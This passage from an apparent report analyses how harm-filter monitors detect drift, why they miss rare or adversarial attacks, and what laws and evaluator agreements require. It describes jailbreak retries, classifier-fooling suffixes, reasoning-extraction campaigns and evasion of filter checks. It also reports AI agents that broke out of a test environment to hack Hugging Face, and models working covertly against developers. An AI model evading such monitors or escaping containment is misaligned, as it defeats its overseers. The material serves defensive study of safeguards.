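where F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. If 90% of the reference scores are below 0.2 but only 60% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.3.

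D also fluctuates when nothing has changed, so the operator has to choose an alarm threshold. Leong ran 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the highest D in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those values. A lower threshold or a shorter window gives earlier warnings but more false ones. Lengthening the window from 100 to 200 scores increased the average delay from 39.7 to 45.6 prompts and slightly reduced the number of false alarms.

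The experiment covered four classifiers: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and two much smaller models based on DeBERTa, a language model often used for classification. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests, prompts in Singlish or jailbreaks from public collections. The monitor eventually raised an alarm on all 800 streams. For 68 of them it did so before the new prompts arrived, and for 45 it also raised an alarm on a matching stream with no change. Excluding both groups, which overlap, leaves 694 valid detections, or 86.8%. The average delay ranged from 23.5 prompts for one DeBERTa model on jailbreaks to 93.9 for Llama Guard on Singlish.

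These results show that the monitor detects a change in traffic, which is different from a decline in accuracy. The prompts before the change were harmless and most of those afterwards were harmful, so a classifier that recognised every harmful prompt would have set off the alarm by scoring them correctly. In one kind of new traffic, harmful passages were hidden in long texts, but the software cut every text to its first 1,000 characters. The alarm went off even though the classifiers received only harmless padding from 200 of the 300 texts.

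Ordinary variety in prompts can also set off the monitor. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including computer code and creative writing, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on representative traffic lowered it to 2.6%. An operator who sets the threshold on a uniform test set should therefore expect many more false alarms after deployment.

### Estimating errors from the classifier's activations

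Sandoval and Topcu tried to monitor something closer to accuracy. They trained small linear probes on a classifier's internal activations to estimate the probability that each verdict contradicts the operator's written policy. One probe checks "safe" verdicts for missed harm, and another checks "unsafe" verdicts for harmless content that was blocked. A language model, GPT-5-Nano, labelled the training data by applying the policy.

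If the probes are well calibrated, verdicts with an estimated 10% chance of error are wrong 10% of the time, and the average estimate equals the error rate without anyone labelling new traffic. But this requires calibration on current traffic, which drift can destroy. The monitor therefore counts how often the estimated chance of error is high and raises an alarm when the count stays above its reference level. This catches a decline only if probes trained on older traffic estimate a high chance of error for the new misses.

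The main test used Llama Guard 3 and WildGuardMix, a research collection of prompts and replies. After 2,000 ordinary items, the researchers mixed in one category of harm that the probes had not seen in training, such as fraud or disinformation, and raised its share steadily from zero to 30% over the next 19,000 items. The published figures come from several experiments that are easy to confuse.

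| Experiment | Runs | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting a new category as its share rises | 100 (ten categories, ten runs each) | All set off the alarm, at a median share of 11.5% |
| Clean traffic with nothing added | 90 | 14 false alarms |
| Repairing the probes after an alarm, in a separate set of runs | 100 | 79 repaired within the labelling budget |
| Comparing detection before and after repair | The 79 repaired | Higher in 44, unchanged in 27, lower in 8 |

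The 11.5% is the new category's share of all traffic when the alarm first went off. The share of harmful traffic was different, because each category included items that GPT-5-Nano judged safe and the ordinary traffic already contained some harmful items. With the new category's share rising at a constant rate, about 420 of its items would have arrived by the first alarm.

The 14 false alarms in 90 runs give a rate of 15.6% (95% confidence interval 8.8% to 24.7%), but the true uncertainty is larger because all 90 runs drew on a single clean stream. Each run covered 19,000 items. The service in the earlier chatbot example handles about 526 times that many conversations a day, so at the same rate it would get about 80 false alarms daily. If checking each alarm took 600 labels, the number a typical repair used, the operator would need about 245 reviewers, each labelling 200 items a day. The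 operator could instead use a language model as the labeller, monitor only a sample of traffic or raise the alarm threshold, though the last two would delay real warnings.

A plain comparison of scores also detected all 100 injected categories, at a median share of 13.4%, and raised no false alarms in the 90 clean runs. It was only slightly later, so this simpler monitor looks like the better choice for detection alone.

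The probes can also be used to overturn verdicts that are probably wrong. On WildGuardMix, they caught about 35% of the harmful items that Llama Guard 3 had missed. Probes given only the classifier's score caught about 10%, so a company that rents a filter and can't see its activations would benefit much less.

### What counted as a repair

After an alarm, Sandoval and Topcu labelled 300 items, retrained the probes on them and tested the result on another 300. They accepted the update if, compared with before the drift, the detection rate was no more than five percentage points lower and the false alarm rate no more than five points higher. If the update failed, they labelled more items, up to 1,200 in addition to the test set.

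A system therefore counted as "repaired" if it met this standard, even if detection hadn't improved. In 35 of the 79 repairs, the old probes had detected at least as much harm as the new ones on the same test items, so they still met the detection standard when the alarm went off.

The median improvement across all 79 repairs was 1.4 percentage points, which is small for test sets of this size. One set of 300 items contained 47 harmful ones, so a single harmful item changed the detection rate by 2.1 points. In one case, every repair attempt failed and the researchers retrained the classifier itself. When they later tested on 2,820 items, the original classifier with updated probes also passed.

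Repeated repairs can also make the alarm less sensitive, because after each one the monitor treats traffic that includes the new category as normal. Sandoval and Topcu ran five sequences of successive attacks, and in two of them the last attack set off no alarm. The two missed attacks involved fraud and material harm, which had set off the alarm every time in the separate detection experiment. In the fraud case, more than half of the reference traffic consisted of earlier attacks. Without an alarm nobody labelled any items, so the researchers could not say whether the attack had done any damage.

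### What a conformal guarantee promises

Conformal prediction replaces a single verdict with a set of plausible verdicts, designed to contain the correct one at least, say, 90% of the time. For a harm filter, the set can contain "harmless", "harmful", both or neither. If it contains both or neither, the system can pass the item to a person.

The method starts with labelled calibration items. The operator scores each one as one minus the probability the classifier gave to the correct verdict, so a higher score means a worse prediction. With 99 calibration items, the cut-off for a 90% guarantee is the 90th smallest score. For a new item, the operator scores each possible verdict in the same way, and the set includes every verdict that scores no higher than the cut-off. If the new item comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its correct verdict is equally likely to take any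 of the 100 places in the ranking, so there is a 90% chance that it falls in the first 90 and the set includes the correct verdict. This works however inaccurate the classifier is, although a poor one will produce many sets with both verdicts.

The argument requires exchangeability, meaning the order of the items carries no information, so any of the 100 could equally well have come last. Drift breaks this assumption because it makes the newest item differ systematically from the older ones. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that correlations between items can break it too. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) reduce the effect of such violations by giving more weight to some calibration items, such as recent ones.

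A theorem in *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) limits how much coverage (here, the share of sets that contain the correct verdict) drift can cost one version of the method:

coverage ≥ 1 − 2α − (2/n) × Σ dᵢ,

where α is the error level the operator chooses and dᵢ is the distance between the distribution of the i-th earlier item and that of the new one. The distance is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event. With α = 0.05 and no drift, coverage is at least 90%. If every distance is 0.1, the guaranteed minimum falls to 70%.

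A rare attack barely affects this guarantee, because it applies to the average over all traffic. If one new conversation in 100,000 comes from an attack and the rest are unchanged, the distance is at most 0.00001 and the guaranteed minimum falls by only 0.002 percentage points. For the same reason, a system that called every conversation harmless could meet a 90% guarantee while missing all the harmful ones. A useful guarantee about harmful conversations would require labelled examples of them from current traffic, which the operator lacks.

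### Trying to restore the guarantee

Leong measured how far coverage fell when harmful paraphrases replaced harmless prompts, and whether reweighting the calibration items could restore it without new labels.

| Classifier | Before the change | After the change | After reweighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation (also based on DeBERTa) | 88% | 36.5% | 37% |
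| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

Reweighting gives more influence to calibration items that resemble the new traffic. To find them, Leong trained a simple model to tell old items from new ones using the classifier's activations, which are hundreds or thousands of numbers per item. For three classifiers, the model separated the two groups perfectly. It then gave every calibration item the same minimum weight, which left the calibration practically unchanged, and the software reported no error.

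In a test with collected jailbreaks, compressing the activations to 32 numbers raised coverage from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. But Leong didn't measure how often the sets contained both verdicts, and a system can reach 100% coverage by always including both and sending everything to a person. All the calibration items were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, so the original guarantee would probably have failed even if the wording had stayed similar.

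### Reasoning models that never reach a verdict

Some developers use a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers, to judge whether a prompt is dangerous. The hidden reasoning counts towards the limit on output length. If the limit is too low, the model reaches it before answering and returns an empty reply, which the surrounding software may treat as a verdict.

Leong asked three models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate 100 prompts for risk. With a limit of 16 tokens, none returned a valid rating. With a limit of 500, they returned 100, 100 and 99 valid ratings, which separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly.

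Limits between these extremes are more misleading, because a developer who tried the system on everyday questions would think it worked. o3 needed 46 tokens to give a valid rating half the time on simple harmless prompts, but 117 on harmful prompts with a string of characters added to fool a classifier. At a limit of 80 tokens, the fitted curve for harmless prompts implies that more than 99% get a rating, but only 13% of the attack prompts got one. The attack prompts differed from the harmless ones in both length and content, so the experiment doesn't show which difference made o3 need more tokens.

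Software that treats an empty reply as "safe" would let most of those attacks through. Leong's own software treated it as "unsafe", which caused false alarms. Operators can count empty replies without labels, but when attacks are rare the overall count will hardly change, so they need known-answer tests as well.

### A change over time that unlabelled signals missed

In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) combined several monitors, any of which could trigger an update of the classifier. In one experiment, they trained a small classifier on older comments from Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments on news sites, and tested it on comments from 2017. In the other, they trained it on the Jigsaw collection of toxic comments and tested it on DynaHate, which contains hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers.

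| Signal | Needs human labels | Change in later news comments | Change in DynaHate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance between old and new wording | No | 0.078 | 0.280 |
| Classifier's uncertainty | No | +0.007 | +0.219 (alarm) |
| Average toxicity score | No | −0.001 | +0.141 (alarm) |
| Share flagged as toxic | No | −0.001 | +0.165 (alarm) |
| Share attacking people's identity | Yes | +0.033 (alarm) | Not available |
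| Share toxic but missed | Yes | +0.012 (alarm) | +0.131 (alarm) |

The news comments are the closest example of natural drift in the three papers, and none of the label-free signals raised an alarm on them. Xin and colleagues present this as evidence for using several monitors. It is also evidence that label-free signals can fail to detect a real increase in missed harm. Their monitor for missed toxic comments used the true labels, which a live system usually wouldn't have in time. They suggest delayed reviews or disagreement between models as substitutes, but did not test either.

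Like the prevalence figures that platforms publish, that monitor's reading rises when toxic comments become more common. The published figures imply that about half of the 2017 test comments were toxic, far more than in ordinary traffic.

On DynaHate, an update with 800 selected examples raised the detection rate from 71.1% to 85.2%. The accuracy figures imply that the false alarm rate also rose, from about 63% to 71%. Xin and colleagues also chose a new threshold after the update, aiming for 85% detection, so a lower threshold may explain part of the gain. They report that selected examples worked better than random ones, but this comparison is unreliable because the two sets of figures imply different shares of toxic comments in what should be the same test set.

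### Would a rare attack set off an alarm?

In these experiments, the new material made up a large part of the traffic. Leong's monitor detected a steady attack 80% of the time only once about 20% of prompts were harmful. A method called CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over a long period, took about 930 prompts to detect an attack when 4% of them were harmful. But this was a simulation with artificial scores. When the harmless traffic was more varied, CUSUM's false alarm rate barely changed in one of two runs and approached 100% in the other.

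Harmful conversations in the chatbot example make up 0.001% of traffic. If an attack replaces a share ε of traffic, it can change the true difference between the two score distributions by at most ε. With a very large reference set, chance alone pushes D above about 1.36/√n in 5% of windows of n items. For the attack to have an effect that large, the window must contain about

n = (1.36 / ε)²

items. That is about 1,150 items for an attack that makes up 4% of traffic, and 18.5 billion for one that makes up 0.001%, which the example service would take five years to handle. Monitoring each subject separately would help if the attack is concentrated. An attack that makes up 10% of conversations about toxins, for instance, would need a window of only about 185 of them.

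A monitor that tracks a classifier's scores may miss even a common attack if the attack prompts score like harmless ones. Leong tested 22 harmful prompts with added characters that a computer search had chosen to fool the DeBERTa classifier. The classifier scored most of them at about 0.01, like harmless prompts, and its monitor missed the attack in 38 of 40 runs. Llama Guard gave most of the same prompts high scores, and a monitor on its scores raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs. The runs all reused the same few prompts, so they don't give a reliable detection rate, but they suggest that a second classifier can reveal some attacks on the first.

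Sandoval and Topcu's probes might detect a successful attack that leaves the scores unchanged, because the probes use the activations. The experiments don't test this, since the injected items came from new categories of harm in an existing collection and weren't written to get past the monitor.

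## What standards and laws require to be monitored

No AI-specific rule prescribes which of these methods a company must use to check its filters. The main US government report on monitoring deployed AI systems lists the difficulties without recommending a method. The EU, California and New York regulate developers of the most capable models, but none requires those developers to report a filter's detection rate, false alarm rate, availability or coverage. Outside checks have grown faster since October 2026, mostly through voluntary agreements between AI companies and evaluators.

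### A catalogue of problems from NIST

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as report AI 800-4, draws on three online workshops and 87 papers. The workshops, held in April and May 2025, had 33 experts from federal agencies, 26 from outside government and 157 participants from a NIST consortium. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' comments and extracts from the papers by topic.

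Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes. The two smaller workshops were by invitation only. The results show what practitioners worry about, but not how common or serious each problem is.

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories. The last column below adds an example of how each could apply to a filter.

| Category | What it measures | Example for a filter |
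| --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Detection and false alarm rates |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Availability |
| Human factors | How people interact with the system | Whether users notice a fallback |
| Security | Vulnerability to attack and misuse | Jailbreaks that get past the filter |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Whether the company reports incidents on time |
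| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects on people | Whether refusals hold back a field of research |

This scheme has no obvious category for coverage. A filter missing from one route, as happened on Anthropic's contractor platforms, could count as a functional, operational or security failure, so if a company gives each category to a different team, no team might be responsible for it. Operational monitoring also came up less often than most other categories in both the workshops and the papers.

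Several of the gaps directly affect filters. Correct verdicts on live traffic are often "delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable", according to one paper that Rao and colleagues quote. Participants didn't know how to tell when a model had become stale, or how frequent repairs would affect drift monitoring. Sandoval and Topcu ran into the problem with repairs when their repaired monitor began treating earlier attacks as normal traffic. Other participants wanted baselines and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review, but the report doesn't propose any.

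Logs can also be difficult to combine and share. To compare the requests a model answered with the verdicts its filter returned, a company needs to bring together records from different parts of the system, which may be hard when those parts run on different machines. Sharing logs with outsiders is harder still, because they may contain personal data that the company can't legally pass on without consent.

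Workshop participants also raised Goodhart's law, which says that measures tend to become unreliable once people are under pressure to improve them, and the streetlight effect, the habit of looking where data are easiest to get. A company that judges its filter by the number of flags risks both problems, because it can raise that number by lowering the threshold, and the number excludes everything the filter missed.

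The report sets no metric, threshold or testing schedule, so a company cannot comply with it or violate it. NIST's web summary, *New Report*, describes the report's main contribution as identifying and documenting the challenges. How often to monitor is still an open question (one participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?"), as is who should do it.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

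The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties cover filters only indirectly, as one way to reduce risk. The Digital Services Act explicitly requires platforms to publish indicators of accuracy and error for automated moderation.

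Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter lists filtering inputs and outputs among possible safeguards, and says that safeguards should withstand attacks such as jailbreaks. Companies that sign it agree to keep monitoring their models after release, for example through user feedback and bug bounties. They also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that describes its safeguards and their limitations. A company could include a detection rate as evidence, but the chapter doesn't require one or specify how to calculate it.

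The Code also provides for outside evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that it calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. They found that evaluators who test for dangerous capabilities before release often get limited model access, information and time. If a company lets an evaluator send prompts but withholds the filter's logs, the evaluator can count how many test attacks get through but can't check whether every route has a filter.

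### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first US law to regulate developers of frontier models, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, apply safeguards and use outside parties to judge whether the safeguards work. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

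The law lets developers choose their own measures, which gives them a reason to make vague commitments. A company can break the law by missing a target set in its framework, such as keeping detection above 95%, but it has no figure to miss if it promises only to "monitor safeguards regularly". Participants in the NIST workshops similarly complained that organisations have reasons to withhold information that would be useful to society but unfavourable to themselves.

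Companies don't automatically have to report a filter failure as an incident. California's definition of a critical safety incident centres on death, injury, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers to escape control. Anthropic found no clear misuse of the contractor route that went unfiltered for eleven months, so that gap would probably not have qualified. Requiring companies to report any long loss of filter coverage would catch such failures before anyone was hurt.

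New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. It doesn't prescribe error rates for filters either. Illinois SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. These audits may reveal little about filters if auditors only check whether a company followed its own written procedures, because a filter with a poor detection rate could still pass.

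California has also used more general law. On 16 November 2026, the state sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the attorney general accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance by testing models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation and would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The case concerns how agents behaved during testing, so even a win for the state might have little bearing on filters on customers' requests.

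### An auditor who checks what the company intended

On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that the one-page accord is voluntary. Each company agreed to monitor its models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, have an internal team check the controls, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of oversight.

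Under the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the outsider assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This makes each company's intentions the standard. A filter that catches 82% of attacks works as intended if its company aimed for 80%, while one that catches 95% falls short if its company aimed for 99%, even though it would miss far fewer of the same attacks. Anthropic's contractor setting also worked exactly as designed, and an auditor would have had to ask whether anyone had intended to use it on that route.

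The accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet to agree on standards, and these steps may later become law, according to the accord's text. In October, Trump announced a federal "Super Intelligence Force" that is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

The rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Status | Error rates, availability or coverage for filters | Outside check |
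| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Binding | None specified | AI Office can demand information and evaluate models |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | None specified | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; reports to the AI Office |
| California SB 53 | Binding | None specified | Company describes its use of outside parties |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | None specified | State receives incident reports |
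| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Depends on the audit criteria | Annual independent audit |
| White House accord | Voluntary | None specified | External auditor or evaluator |

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that METR was the first evaluator to receive this access. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories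 fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified.

METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. The first limit matters most for filters, because measuring what a filter misses in real use requires reading a sample of what customers sent. METR could still run known-answer tests, compare request counts with verdict counts for each route, and check how Anthropic's staff draw and label their samples, but it would have to rely on those staff for the verdicts on customers' conversations.

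Anthropic gives most evaluators less freedom to publish than it gives METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August *Risk Report*. Its subject is the closest of any reviewer's to the biology filters, but it belongs to the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's publication rights after the review.

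In September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, but Accenture's work is at an early stage and it has less access than METR. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. An evaluator with other contracts to lose has a reason to be lenient, though this doesn't prove that its review is biased.

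### OpenAI's narrower assessments

OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, on terms that vary considerably. It linked the agreements to the accord and said that public reports from independent assessors would give people "a clearer view" of how laboratories manage risks (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

| Evaluator | Task | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
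| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Scope narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results on internal-only models |
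| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

These initial assessments focus on training and internal use, so they don't cover the error rates of filters on customers' requests. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its own agents and found new vulnerabilities. A broader assessment of the monitors depends on OpenAI and METR agreeing on its scope.

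Critics say OpenAI has retreated from Altman's promise. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but objects that the evaluators have no access to the company's Slack messages, can speak only to certain staff and won't check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

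Access affects what an auditor can find. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams searched for a model's hidden objective, and the team without access to the training data failed to find it. Even with good access, the science is weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the test settings.

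### How much to publish

To check a claim that a filter works, outsiders need to know the detection rate, the number of tests and how the testers chose them. Anthropic, for instance, said its June classifier blocked a reported technique in over 99% of cases but didn't give the number of trials. Published figures also let customers compare companies and make it harder for a company to describe a decline as an improvement.

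But detailed figures can help attackers. Suppose a company reveals that its filter catches 99% of attempts in one category of harm and 80% in another. If attempts are independent, an attacker needs an average of 100 to get through in the first category and only five in the second, and so knows to try the second. Test items are even more sensitive, because they can show attackers which wordings the filter detects. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic argues more broadly that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

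The security argument is much weaker for some measures than for others. An attacker can do little with a false alarm rate or last month's availability. A gap in coverage is dangerous to reveal while it is open, but a company can disclose it after closing it, as Anthropic did with the contractor platforms. An overall detection rate is moderately risky to reveal, since it shows how strong the filter is but not where it is weak.

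Confidential reporting to an auditor is a compromise between publishing test results and keeping them secret. The company gives the auditor its detection rates, test items and logs, and the auditor publishes a judgement and the limits of its access. If a filter caught 285 of 300 independent test attacks, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 92% to 97%. The auditor could report that the rate was above 90% without publishing the exact figure, its breakdown by type of harm or any of the attacks. Similarly, airport auditors already report general findings without disclosing detection rates.

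METR's review of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* shows that a reviewer with private evidence can still disagree in public. METR found that the section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had cited. But in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR said it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave the private evidence out of the report, so readers didn't learn whether the secrecy was necessary. Under the October agreement, METR can comment on that too.

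Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The company admits that the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Unlike bank examiners, who have legal authority to be there, METR works at Anthropic by agreement. The EU's AI Office has legal powers of this kind and can receive details that companies leave out of their public summaries. California's law also lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, if they explain the redactions and keep the originals for five years.

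## Where the comparison with airports and clinics breaks down

A detection rate from an airport or a clinic describes one passenger or patient going through screening once. People who want harmful answers from an AI model can try repeatedly, copy what worked for someone else and change their methods. Experts may also disagree about whether a request was harmful at all. A filter's detection rate therefore means something different, although airports and clinics have some similar problems.

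### Retries

If a filter catches 95% of harmful requests, a single attempt has a 5% chance of getting through. As with false alarms in a long session, the chance of at least one success grows with repetition, reaching 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, after 50 independent attempts. The filter therefore stops only about one in 13 of the people willing to try 50 times. In breast screening, repetition helps the screener, because a radiologist may find a tumour that a colleague missed at the previous screen.

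The 92% calculation treats every request as equally hard to block. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the chance of success vary between requests, following a beta distribution with parameters α and β. With α = 0.4 and β = 7.6, the average chance per attempt is still 5%, but many requests almost never succeed and a few succeed easily. The paper's formula then gives about a 56% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts, and 86% in 1,000. Retries still help the attacker a great deal, but less than the simple calculation suggests.

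Ranking attacks by their success on the first attempt can also put them in the wrong order. When Feng and colleagues attacked GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, one method did worse than another at first but had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt.

Resending a blocked prompt unchanged won't get it past an input classifier with a fixed threshold, because its score stays the same. But the model's replies vary, so an output classifier scores new text each time. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a model answered each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, with no jailbreak added, and gave at least one harmful answer to about 42% of them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) sampled up to 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests. The share of requests that got at least one harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, rose from 1.6% with one answer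 to 74% with 10,000. Both experiments tested how models respond, so they don't show how many of the harmful answers a separate filter would have caught.

Airports discourage retries by punishing people who are caught, so hardly anyone would get 50 tries. TSA officers found 6,678 firearms at checkpoints in 2024 (TSA, 2025). Police remove the passenger and, depending on local law, may arrest or cite them. TSA can also impose a fine of up to $14,950.

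An AI company can ban accounts. If its filter flags 95% of attacks and it bans an account after three flags, an attacker with one account has a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) of getting through before the ban. With ten accounts, the chance is 79%. How much a ban helps therefore depends mostly on how hard it is to open another account.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring, in hours, the trouble that safeguards cause an attacker. One red team attacks the filter and is told when it would have lost an account, but keeps its access. Another red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and the company adds that time to the first team's total for every ban. Delays from rate limits can be counted the same way, since 50 attempts at ten a day take five days.

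In practice, bans have been much weaker than arrests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse of Claude that the company uncovered between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a platform that gave virologists covert access to AI models. Its operator returned within days of a ban and was using subscriptions under new identities within weeks.

### One jailbreak, many users

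A jailbreak that works for one user of an AI service will often work for the rest, because they all face the same classifier. In medical screening, a radiologist who overlooks a tumour doesn't cause a radiologist in another town to overlook one. In one case in the September report, an AI lab sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different technique for extracting the model's hidden reasoning. Nearly all failed, but the lab then used the few techniques that had worked in a larger operation. The low success rate in the trial would therefore have been a very poor forecast of what came next.

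An average detection rate can hide this kind of failure. A filter that catches 95% of harmful requests over a year might miss 5% every day, or it might catch everything for 347 days and nothing for the other 18. In the chatbot example, if half of the people with harmful requests started using a jailbreak that always worked, detection would fall from 95% to 47.5%. The usual confidence interval doesn't account for such a drop, because it assumes that misses are independent.

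The damage from a sudden failure depends on how long attackers need to cause harm. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak appearing after launch. In their example, inexperienced attackers needed a long time to carry out a harmful project, so the estimated risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit, and a one-month deadline for repairs was short enough. They chose the parameters for illustration and acknowledge that a month would be too slow if an attacker could cause large-scale harm in a few days.

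Airports can also share failures. Their checkpoints use the same equipment and procedures, and the covert tests of 2015 had similar results at every airport. But anyone can paste a copied jailbreak into a chat window, while a smuggler who copies a method has to carry it out in person and risk arrest.

Attackers also have a reason not to share their jailbreaks. The blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that a jailbreak loses value as it is used, because the developer can more easily discover and patch it. If so, the best jailbreaks may spread slowly, but the developer would also take longer to learn of them. Until then, the filter would offer almost no protection against the people who had them.

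### Attackers who adapt

Unlike tumours, attackers adapt to screening, and some have automated this. Anthropic's report describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and kept rebuilding it until it went undetected. The virology platform ran its own version of a known-answer test, which sent forbidden prompts through the platform's software and failed if they reached Claude instead of a more permissive model.

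That second case would also distort the filter's figures. Once the platform sent its forbidden prompts elsewhere, Anthropic would receive and flag fewer of them, even though the research continued. A company could easily mistake that drop for a decline in misuse.

The UK AI Security Institute expects new ways around safeguards to appear after a model's release and more people to try them, so results on an old set of attacks become less informative. If testers replace the whole set, a change in the score may only mean that the new attacks are harder. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, suggests combining a stable set with fresh items that developers haven't seen. If detection held at 97% on the stable set but fell to 75% on the fresh one, the filter would probably be working as before while attackers had changed their methods. A fall on both would suggest a fault in the filter.

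Medical tests also have targets that change. Most rapid malaria tests in Africa look for a protein called HRP2, and some malaria parasites have lost the gene for it. *Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia* (Feleke, Reichert and colleagues, 2021) studied 12,572 people with symptoms at 108 health facilities near Ethiopia's borders and estimated that HRP2 tests would miss 9.7% of cases of falciparum malaria, the deadliest form, because of the missing gene. The figure was 1.1% in one region and 14.9% in another.

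The genetic evidence suggested that the deletion had spread recently from a single origin, much as a copied jailbreak spreads. *Molecular, Transcriptomic, and Proteomic Characterization of Plasmodium Infections that Evade Detection*, a small study in another Ethiopian town, reported that a rapid test missed 26 of 29 falciparum infections.

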